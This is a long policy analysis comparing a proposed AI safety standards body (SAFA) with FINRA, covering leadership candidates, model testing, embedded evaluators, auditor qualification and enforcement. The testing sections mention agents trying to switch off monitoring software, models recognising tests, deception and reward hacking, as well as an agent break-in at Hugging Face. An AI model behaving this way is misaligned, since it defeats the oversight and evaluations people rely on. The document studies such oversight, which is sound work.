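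### The people considered for SAFA

The three founders had discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser by late September 2026. According to 李, the names for the leadership posts included:

- Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House
- Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state
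- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano were under discussion as scientific advisers. Barnes founded and runs METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI.

The founders had not yet approached some of the people on the list, and The Information's sources could not confirm that everyone on it was still being considered. The companies had reportedly approached Krishnan about the chief executive's job (金融界, *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*, 2026). News coverage through November reported no appointments.

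The list of candidates balances Republicans and Democrats, which would help SAFA survive a change of government. But political balance doesn't make the candidates more independent of the founders, and several would be hard to classify under FINRA's rules.

Krishnan was a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz before he worked in the White House from January 2025 to June 2026. FINRA's one-year rule would not exclude him for his time as an investor, which ended more than a year ago. But former partners in venture firms often keep a share of the profits from funds raised while they were there, and those funds may own stakes in AI companies. A chief executive with such an interest would not be independent until he gave it up. If SAFA applied the one-year rule to government service too, Krishnan could not start until June 2027, after the planned launch.

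His past may matter less than the terms of the job. If the three founders could dismiss the chief executive, nobody in the post would be independent of them. If only a board with an outside majority could do so, a former investor with no remaining stake might be acceptable.

Barnes's case is about access to models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations piece from July, evaluators got access to frontier models at each company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. An evaluator that refuses all payment from a laboratory can therefore still depend on it for access. FINRA's ban on a "material business relationship" was written for people who buy and sell services, and might not cover that dependence.

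An adviser who ran an evaluation group would have a second conflict. SAFA plans to set the qualifications for auditors and could write them to suit that group. The adviser could stay out of decisions about auditors, and SAFA's members could give all qualified evaluators a contractual right of access that no single company could withdraw. Excluding everyone who depends on access would be a mistake, because it would rule out many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

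FINRA's rules leave a larger gap for scientists who own shares in a member. The by-laws treat a shareholder as part of the industry if the shares give control of a firm, and they presume control at 20% of the voting stock. A smaller holding matters only if it amounts to a material business relationship, which the by-laws do not define, as Stoltmann and Edwards point out. A scientist who owned 0.01% of a laboratory worth $500 billion would have $50 million in shares but be far below the 20% threshold.

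With only three members in SAFA, the shares could also make the scientist too strict, because a rule that delayed the other two companies' models might raise the shares' value. SAFA should therefore require its governors, executives and senior scientists to sell their shares in any frontier developer. Shares in Google's parent company are easy to sell, but shares in a private company may not be. Anyone unable to sell could transfer the shares to an independent trustee, who would sell them when possible.

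Christiano's seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board raises the question of what counts as working for a member. FINRA does not automatically treat a brokerage firm's independent directors as industry people, while the SEC's rule for its own staff would forbid the directorship. The SEC's rule suits SAFA better, because Christiano has a legal duty to the foundation as a director, and the foundation controls OpenAI, for which SAFA would set standards.

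### Protection from the president

Thomas argues that a private board is now safer than an agency because of *Trump v. Slaughter*, the decision that lets the president remove the heads of independent agencies at will. The case began in March 2025, when President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without accusing her of misconduct. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935.

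A president who wanted a blocked model released could therefore dismiss the head of an AI agency and appoint someone willing to approve it. Recent events at CAISI suggest this risk is real. According to Kahn, the administration replaced its first choice as director, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months without a public explanation. His departure left federal AI oversight without a permanent head, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

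A private board would be harder for the president to control, but Congress could undo that protection by involving the government too closely in choosing its members. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit corporation that regulates auditors, and had the SEC appoint its members. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court treated those members as government officers and struck down the strict limits on removing them. The Court distinguished the board from SROs in the securities industry because the government had created the board and appointed its members.

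This makes the first board hard to choose. Thomas's double majority cannot work until there are sitting governors to vote, so he suggests that the statute either name the first independent governors or create a selection committee drawn from industry, the supervising agency, civil society and politics. If Congress named them, the body would look more like the accounting board, and a court might let the president dismiss its governors. A committee with a minority of officials would probably be less risky.

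SAFA avoids this legal problem because the government would appoint nobody. But its founders would choose the first board, and if that board chose its own successors, as FINRA's does for its public seats, the founders' preferences could last for years. The president's administration could not dismiss SAFA's directors, but it could still pressure the companies that picked them, as the export-control order against Anthropic showed in June.

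FINRA's history gives the founders a partial defence. For the first board in 2007, the parent company of the New York Stock Exchange appointed five public governors, FINRA's predecessor appointed five, and they jointly chose one more. For three years, only their own group could remove the governors from each side. The regulated industry's existing institutions thus picked the first people meant to check it. But they did so under by-laws the SEC had approved, and the merged body took over duties the law already imposed.

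SAFA's founders could do better than FINRA did by asking an outside committee to choose a majority of the first board, giving those directors fixed terms and surrendering the right to dismiss them. These steps don't need a statute, but they would require three companies to give up control of SAFA before knowing what it will decide about their models.

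## Examination and testing

An independent board can do little without knowing what the companies are doing, and most of the evidence is inside them. FINRA collects evidence about brokerage firms by visiting them, monitoring the markets and ordering people to answer questions.

### How FINRA learns what firms do

FINRA examines each member firm every one to four years, and goes most often to the firms it considers riskiest. Suppose a firm has been selling stakes in private property ventures to retired people. Before the visit, FINRA asks for a list of sales, the firm's written procedures and its staff's emails. The examiners pick a sample of customers and compare what each told the firm about their savings with what the broker sold them and the commission the broker earned. They also interview the manager responsible for checking the sales. Afterwards they send the firm a confidential report,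 and the firm replies in writing. FINRA can also carry out an unscheduled examination after a complaint or a tip.

A dishonest firm that hides papers from FINRA's examiners still cannot easily hide its trades, because exchanges and brokers report their orders and trades. FINRA's software searches hundreds of billions of market events a day for suspicious patterns, such as a trader placing and canceling orders to move a price. The firm under suspicion cannot choose which of these records FINRA sees. No outside body has a comparable record of what AI models do, because the developers hold the logs.

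FINRA's Rule 8210 lets its staff require a member firm, or anyone who works for one, to hand over documents, open its books for copying and testify under oath. The staff do not need a court's permission, and a broker who resigns generally remains subject to the rule for two years afterward. Because FINRA is a private body, courts have generally not let the constitutional right against self-incrimination shield brokers from FINRA's penalties for refusing to answer.

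FINRA's power to demand information under Rule 8210 is narrower than a subpoena, since FINRA cannot use it on outsiders such as a broker's customers. Brokers comply because refusing can end their careers. SAFA's founders could copy the rule almost word for word into a membership contract, but a founder that disliked a request could leave SAFA and go on selling AI.

### The 30-day review

Hassabis's standards body would examine the model itself. In the voluntary phase, developers would share a frontier model up to 30 days before release. That wording sets no minimum, so a developer that shared its model three days before release would comply.

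In the review Hassabis describes, testers would measure the model's capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. With agents, they could also look for attempts to get around safety guardrails and signs of deception. They would check for good practices, such as presenting the model's reasoning in a form people can read. The body would update its tests regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and replace those that had become too easy or out of date.

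At first, the body would develop the tests in consultation with the laboratories. Later it would write its own "held-out" tests, which developers would not see in advance. This is meant to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns the right response to particular questions but not the general behaviour the questions are supposed to measure.

Suppose a test contains 500 requests for help with a weapon, and the developer knows 300 of them. It trains the model to refuse those 300, but the model still helps with 40% of the others. The model will then give 80 harmful answers out of 500, or 16%, although it would help with 40% of new requests. This can happen even if the developer didn't intend to cheat, because known test questions easily end up in training data.

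Tests withheld from developers are hard to keep secret. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer could record the questions. The testers could run the model on their own machines, but they would have to guard a copy of the model, one of the most valuable files in the industry.

Secrecy also makes the tests harder to check. A developer whose model fails cannot tell whether the questions were faulty, and neither can outside scientists. The body could publish questions after retiring them, so that people could at least find the mistakes later. It would also have to reuse some questions from one quarter to the next to compare a model tested in March with one tested in June, although each reuse gives a question another chance to leak.

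### Checking conduct and measuring ability

Better tests would not remove a deeper difference between FINRA's work and an AI regulator's:

1. An examiner can show that a company broke a rule only if the rule already exists and there is a record of what the company did.
2. FINRA's examiners usually have both.
3. An AI body would have to measure what a new model can do, and there is no agreed method for turning test results into a judgement that the model is safe.
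4. FINRA's methods would therefore not tell an AI body whether a model is safe, even if it copied them perfectly.

The rules FINRA enforces are a little less clear than the second premise implies. Brokers must act in a customer's "best interest", for example, and reasonable people can disagree about what that requires. But FINRA can draw on decades of decisions about similar sales, while an AI tester may be the first to see a particular ability.

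The Council on Foreign Relations paper supports the third premise. According to the paper, there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", nobody reports the uncertainty in test results, and a certificate issued on one day means little for a system that keeps changing. It also argues that no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

A simple measurement can take tens of thousands of trials. Suppose testers want to know how often an agent tries to switch off the software that monitors it. If they run *n* independent trials and see no attempt, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with that confidence, they would need about 30,000 trials without an attempt, or 1,000 a day for 30 days. If customers gave the agent ten million tasks a day, a rate just below that limit would mean almost 1,000 attempts a day.

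That calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, doubts this. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why checking the final version of a model is not enough. One is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. The others are that a model can do serious harm inside the company before release, and that many risks depend as much on the company's controls as on the model. Apollo cites the break-in at Hugging Face as an incident that tests of a final version could not have caught, because it arose much earlier in development.

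Apollo wants to do this kind of embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its example is good.

The third premise is weaker when a test finds a danger. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer, testers can conclude that it has that ability without a theory of measurement. Tests are much better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out, so a regulator could rely on a failed test while treating a pass as weak evidence. Hassabis's plan would eventually require models to pass before entering the American market, and so would rely most on the less reliable result.

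The Council on Foreign Relations paper proposes that the body say openly that its early findings are provisional. It also proposes certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, rather than a single model's score on a particular day.

### What a procedural audit would miss

Google's plan for FARO begins with checks on developers' processes. Each developer would publish a safety framework setting out its risk thresholds, security measures and plans for serious incidents. An independent auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed the framework. The developer would also attest to FARO that it had followed the framework before releasing a substantially new model. Once there were agreed technical standards, FARO could add substantive audits of the models themselves.

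A procedural audit is much closer to FINRA's work than the 30-day review is. The auditor compares conduct with a written rule and does not have to settle any scientific question. Established audit firms could do much of the work, and Google expects them to.

Such an audit can miss a lot, though. Suppose a developer's framework requires a panel of biologists to test each new model, and requires extra safeguards if they find that its advice would help someone make a pathogen. The panel spends an afternoon with the model and finds nothing alarming. The auditor confirms that the panel met, recorded its opinion and followed the framework, so the developer passes. If a week of skilled questioning would have produced a working recipe, the audit would not reveal it. The developer also writes the framework, so it can make the audit easier to pass by promising less.

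Google's safeguards for developers would narrow the audit further by limiting auditors to predefined, standardised sets of documents, such as the "model cards" in which developers summarise their tests. This would protect trade secrets, but it is almost the opposite of Rule 8210, under which the examiner decides what to ask for next. An auditor puzzled by a sentence in a model card might have no right to see the emails behind it.

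A company could also address the auditor's findings before the report became final and went to FARO in confidence. FINRA's examination reports are confidential too, and a chance to fix problems encourages companies to be frank. But the final report should record both the findings and any fixes. Otherwise, FARO could not tell a careful company from one that repeated the same mistake every year and corrected it during each audit.

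An AI regulator still needs procedural audits as well as release tests, because audits could catch some failures that a release test cannot. For example, an audit could find that a laboratory promised to monitor the models its own staff use and then left some of them unmonitored.

### Access, secrets and CAISI

Outside evaluators mostly see what developers agree to show them, though voluntary access can be extensive. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. METR assessed each company's use of AI agents over a fixed period, whether or not the company was about to release a model. This is closer to FINRA's cycle of examinations than anything in Hassabis's essay. The pilot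 also included Meta, which is not among SAFA's founders.

The companies could have declined to take part, and they had to approve what METR disclosed about them. METR wrote that the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise, but readers cannot check this. If the law required companies to give access, a company could not end an awkward inquiry by refusing to take part next time.

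An evaluator who discovers that a model can design a new pathogen cannot safely publish the method. FINRA has never faced this problem, because its examiners can describe exactly how a broker cheated a pensioner. A body with early access to every leading model would also become what the Council on Foreign Relations paper calls "one of the world's highest-value espionage targets".

The proposal has three tiers of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the laboratory, and classified details of dangerous abilities. It calls for these tiers from the first day, on the grounds that officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits. A small group with security clearances would pass on intelligence about real threats to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests.

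SAFA would find it hard to run tests that bear on national security alone, because a private body cannot give its own staff security clearances. It might not be able to test models for nuclear weapons knowledge at all without the government, because under the Atomic Energy Act, information about how to design a nuclear weapon is generally secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out. Hassabis would involve federal agencies and the National Labs in these tests, which avoids the problem.

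By late September, the founders had not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. CAISI could run the tests that need classified information, while SAFA could set standards for the rest, such as tests for deception. Cybersecurity would be hard to assign because some of the work is secret and much of it is not.

Some overlap in testing would be useful if the two bodies used different methods. If each misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If they use the same benchmarks, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second test will add little. Overlap would be harmful if a developer could choose which result to cite. The two bodies could prevent that by agreeing in advance that a serious finding by either would count.

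### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He cited banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

FINRA's examiners visit a firm and leave, but at the largest American banks, teams of government examiners work on site all year. By law they can see essentially everything in the bank. They judge whether it is sound as well as whether it has obeyed the rules, so they can tell a bank that satisfies every rule that it is taking too much risk. That judgement is closer than FINRA's to the one an AI regulator would have to make.

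Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and office space. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

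OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task properly. OpenAI must approve each person. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

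| Examiner | What they can see | What they can publish | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government examiners at a large bank | Essentially everything, by law | Very little; reports are confidential | Almost nothing |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | Its own risk assessments | Can require some redactions, but has no veto |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including at least one internal model, and selected tests and records | Findings about released models only | Decides requests for more access, approves staff and can request redactions |

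Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He praised the choice of evaluators and thought the pilot might satisfy the White House accord, but not Altman's earlier pledge.

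The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction on Transluce, because a release test would miss those models. Two other terms reduce the damage. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce will report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused. Apollo Research, which is placing six people at OpenAI for four months, negotiated a similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency".

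A dispute over one number shows why redactions matter. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, though a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was accurate but gave a calmer impression than the evidence supported. An outsider with access could correct that impression, but readers still could not check most of the data.

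The table also shows that METR and Transluce can publish more than a bank examiner can. A bank examiner does not need publicity, because the agency that receives the report can act on it. METR has no such agency, so it relies mainly on publication for influence.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its authority at will, and it is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

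Anthropic can revoke METR's access, which is the main difference between METR and a bank examiner. But it could not expel METR quietly, and doing so would embarrass a company that advertises its caution. Public examiners can also become too close to the companies they examine. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks, and he found its examiners too deferential. A legal right to stay in the building does not make examiners willing to challenge the people they work beside. SAFA could require its evaluators to rotate between laboratories, although with only three members, they would soon have worked at all of them.

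### Who checks the auditors

Demand for auditors is already growing. In December, the six companies that signed the White House accord, including Meta and all three of SAFA's founders, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will choose auditors before anyone has settled what an AI auditor needs to know.

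SAFA's plan to set qualifications for auditors would meet a real need. SAFA could require auditors to show technical skill, disclose their ties to the companies and refuse work without adequate access. It could build on the AI EvaluatorForum's existing standard for minimum operating conditions, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

Qualification rules for evaluators could also exclude people unfairly. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI. The rules could reasonably bar financial conflicts of interest, but barring evaluators who think AI is dangerous would remove many of the people most likely to look hard for problems.

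The closest financial parallel to SAFA's examination and testing work is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the audit regulator that Congress created in 2002. Before then, American accounting firms reviewed one another. Weeks after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that a review by the rival firm Deloitte had found Andersen's quality controls sound.

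An accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a listed company. The board inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and judge whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee. No more than two of its five members may be accountants.

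As reported, SAFA would copy only FINRA's entry requirement. None of the published accounts describes any inspection of auditors after they qualify, though an auditor who passed the exam could still do careless work later. SAFA would also be run by companies that the auditors examine, so those companies would decide who is qualified to audit them.

The rules for accountants are also stricter about conflicts of interest. An accounting firm may not sell most kinds of consulting to a company whose accounts it audits. Anthropic's evaluators include Accenture, a consulting firm that announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude models to corporate customers. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, but a valuable commercial relationship can create the same conflict.

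The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. It objects that safety claims about AI still depend on the companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. A clearinghouse would address both problems if it also assigned the assessors. However, AI auditors would still have no rules for calculating danger equivalent to the detailed accounting standards that financial auditors use to check a company's profits.

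State law will soon make the question of qualifications more urgent. California's SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as a model for similar laws in New York and Illinois. The Illinois law goes further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster called it the first state law to do so.

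Developers covered by the Illinois law will no longer be able to decline an audit, but they may still have considerable influence over its quality. If SAFA is the only body that qualifies AI auditors by then, Illinois officials may be tempted to accept its list of auditors, and three of the companies facing audits would have decided who could be on that list.

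## Enforcement and sanctions

When FINRA finds that a brokerage firm has broken a rule, it can fine the firm, suspend it or bar it from the industry. SAFA's founders have not announced what would happen to a company that broke one of SAFA's standards. FINRA's record suggests that fines alone would do little to restrain companies that earn billions of dollars a month.

### From investigation to court

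Suppose an examination shows that a firm sold stakes in private real estate ventures to retirees who could not afford to lose the money. FINRA's enforcement lawyers demand more documents and question the brokers under oath. If the lawyers intend to bring charges, they normally tell the firm first, and it can argue against the charges in writing.

Most cases end in a settlement, called a letter of acceptance, waiver and consent. The firm accepts a penalty without admitting or denying the findings and gives up its right to a hearing. In October 2025, for example, Hoopoe Capital Markets of Boston accepted a censure (a formal reprimand) and a $20,000 fine, according to FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions December 2025* (2025).

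If the firm refuses to settle, FINRA files a complaint and a panel hears the case. A FINRA hearing officer leads the panel, which usually also includes two people who work or have worked in the industry. FINRA describes involving member firms in this work as a benefit of self-regulation, because they know the business. SAFA could not easily copy this with three members, because a panellist from a member company would work either for the accused or for one of its two rivals.

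Either side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, a committee of industry and non-industry members that can raise or lower a penalty. The firm can then appeal to the SEC, and after that to a federal appeals court. Wilson-Davis & Co., a brokerage in Salt Lake City, was partway through this process in the autumn of 2025. The council had fined the firm $490,000. It had also fined one of the firm's managers, Byron Barkley, $25,000, suspended him from supervisory roles for six months and required him to retake his qualifying exams. The firm and Barkley appealed to the SEC in August, according to FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions October 2025* (2025). A third defendant did not appeal, and the decision against him became final.

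Even cases that settle can take years. The December report also describes a firm whose representative gained unauthorized access to account numbers for about 8.2 million customers. The firm took about three months to notice. FINRA barred the representative in February 2023, but the firm's case did not appear in the monthly reports until almost three years later.

A fine generally does not fall due while an appeal is pending. The delay does little harm if the misconduct has stopped, but a dangerous AI model could stay on sale throughout the appeal. Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the proposals for an AI regulator and would divide it by the severity of the penalty. The SRO would try to settle disputes by getting the developer to fix the problem, and would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests for a borderline model. The supervising agency would handle large fines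 and the suspension of models already on the market, and could act on its own if the SRO did nothing. This fits the Alpine ruling because a public official would make the most damaging decisions.

### Fines, bars and expulsions

The figures below come from FINRA's *Key Statistics* for the years through 2024 and from its annual report for 2025. Disgorgement means giving up profits from misconduct, and restitution means repaying customers.

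| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fines and disgorgement ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 | 77.6 |
| Restitution ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 | 17.1 |

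FINRA's total fines would have fallen by about a third from 2024 to 2025 without a single $26 million fine against the online broker Robinhood. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 in 2024 (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). FINRA imposed ten fines of $1 million or more, down from 15 in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*.

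FINRA expelled only one firm in 2025, but all its other penalties depend on its power to expel. An expelled firm may no longer lawfully do business with the public, and FINRA can suspend or expel a firm that does not pay a fine. It has few other ways to enforce its penalties. In *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011), a federal appeals court held that FINRA had no authority to sue for an unpaid fine that its predecessor had imposed on a firm it had expelled. Firms pay their fines to stay in business, so a firm that has already lost its membership has much less reason to pay.

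The threat of expulsion is less believable against a very large firm. FINRA's *News Releases & Statements* reports that FINRA expelled Reid & Rudiger, a little-known brokerage, and barred its cofounders, and that it fined UBS Financial Services $20 million for failures in its anti-money-laundering controls. Expelling UBS would have disrupted the accounts of a huge number of innocent customers. An AI regulator would face this problem with every member, since hospitals, banks and government offices may all depend on a frontier developer's models.

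FINRA relies heavily on penalties for individuals. It can bar a broker who cheated a customer, or a manager who ignored the warnings, without closing the firm. Thomas suggests that the safety officers who approve an AI developer's evaluations could similarly need a licence from the SRO. An officer who signed a false report could then lose the licence. The threat might also help an honest officer resist pressure from executives, who would have to find another licensed person willing to sign. But the penalty would not reach the chief executive who ordered the launch unless the rules also covered senior managers.

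### The record against FINRA

Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low. According to Kahn, Bennett thinks some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine "than devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations". For example, a firm that saves $10 million a year on compliance staff and pays a $15 million fine once every five years would come out $35 million ahead over that period. Kahn's article does not include figures on how many firms make this choice.

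A rule that took effect in 2022 lets FINRA designate a brokerage with an unusually bad record as "restricted". FINRA can make such a firm set money aside, and investors can see the designation in FINRA's public database. FINRA designated no firms in the rule's first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, identified at least 13 that it thought qualified, based on customer complaints, regulatory actions and ties to brokers from expelled firms.

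SLCG had only public information, and its clients include lawyers who may benefit from criticism of brokers. The rule also lets a firm argue its case and gives it one chance to avoid the designation by cutting staff, so some of the 13 firms may have avoided it legitimately. Still, the rule is meant to warn investors about dangerous firms, and it produced no warnings in a year when SLCG found 13 candidates.

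*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, is the broadest study of misconduct in the industry. They used FINRA's public database to follow about 1.2 million current and former financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. They counted events such as regulatory penalties, criminal convictions and customer complaints that ended in a settlement or an award, then tracked what happened to each adviser's career.

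About 7% of advisers had a misconduct record, and the share was above 15% at some of the largest firms. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found work in the industry again within a year.

The study is strong evidence that known offenders often stayed in the business, but weaker evidence about FINRA itself, because it could not compare the industry with one that had no FINRA or a stricter one. A firm may settle a weak complaint because a hearing would cost more, so barring everyone with a settlement would punish some innocent people. But the fivefold difference in risk could have justified FINRA watching these advisers much more closely.

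FINRA generally responds to criticism of its enforcement by saying that formal cases show only part of its work. Many investigations end with informal action, and FINRA says it gives priority to cases involving repeat offenders, older investors or harm to customers. In 2025 it expanded a programme that alerts firms to possible problems so they can fix them early, and it counted 602 alerts as remediated. FINRA says it bases fines on the facts of each case and its published guidelines, and puts repaying customers first when it can.

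Some outsiders find the explanation plausible. Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* notes that rising markets produce fewer complaints and that there are fewer firms to punish. Brian Rubin of Eversheds Sutherland told the magazine that FINRA seemed to prefer fixing problems to punishing them, at least in less severe cases. InvestmentNews quoted a blunter analysis, which called the 2025 figures "a significant reining-in of FINRA's enforcement program".

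A regulator that gets firms to correct mistakes quickly may protect more people than one that spends three years winning a fine. But the public cannot inspect an informal resolution, so it has to trust FINRA's judgment that the problem was small and that the firm fixed it. An AI body that relied on informal resolutions would need to at least publish how often each developer's problems recurred.

### What SAFA could do without a law

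As of early December 2026, no published account described a penalty that SAFA could impose. Stan wrote in September that its enforcement powers "have not been set out", and later coverage has not filled the gap. 李 does not name any sanctions either. A voluntary body could still do four things to a member that broke its standards:

- It could publish the violation. This would be quick and cheap, provided that SAFA's staff could publish without the founders' permission.
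- It could expel the member. The company would lose its vote and some prestige, but it could go on selling its models.
- It could charge a penalty under the membership contract. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract term that exists only to punish, so a large penalty could fail. The founders could reduce this risk by paying a deposit in advance and letting an outside arbitrator decide who forfeits it.
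- It could withhold a certificate from the model. This would matter only if customers, insurers or governments wanted to see one.

Publication is probably the most useful of these for a new body. Large customers and investors would want to know if a developer had released a model against the advice of a body it helped to found. But publicity has less effect if it becomes routine, and a company with a popular model may decide that its customers will not care.

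The White House accord of September 2026 shows how little a signed promise may commit a company to. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no mechanism to enforce the accord. President Trump called it "morally binding" and listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to act against a company that breaks a public promise to its customers.

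### Who could add force

Without waiting for Congress, government purchasers could buy only certified models, as Thomas proposes for his own version of the body. But they could also waive this requirement. A defence department that badly wanted the newest model might accept it without a certificate, and other developers would notice that exceptions were possible.

Insurers might put steadier pressure on developers by charging businesses more for using uncertified models, or by refusing to cover the damage those models caused. Even customers who had never heard of SAFA would then have a reason to ask for its certificate. However, insurers usually set prices from past losses, and frontier models have little loss history. The largest developers could also afford to go without insurance themselves.

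OpenAI faces a class action in California over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Duball, the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Courts often treat an industry's standards as evidence of what a careful company would do, so a developer that ignored a SAFA standard could have a harder time defending itself in such cases.

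The same standards could also help a developer that had followed them defend itself in court, even if they were weak. But courts do not have to accept an industry's view of what is careful enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few owners supplied radios at the time. A judge could similarly find that all of SAFA's members had been careless. However, lawsuits usually begin after someone has been harmed, which is too late for the worst risks SAFA is meant to prevent.

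State laws offer a more direct route to enforcement. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, including how they incorporate industry standards. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer committed in its framework to meeting SAFA's standards, breaching them could violate state law.

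New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A developer can avoid much of this by writing a vague framework. A commitment to "consider SAFA's guidance" would be almost impossible to break, whereas a commitment not to release a model that fails a SAFA test would be easy to check. Ziosi lists how detailed frameworks must be among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law. That choice could affect SAFA's power more than anything in its charter, at least until Congress acts.

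### How large a penalty has to be

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the expected penalty is greater than the gain from breaking it:

*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *p* is the probability that someone detects and punishes the violation, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain. If *p* is one in four, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain to deter the violation.

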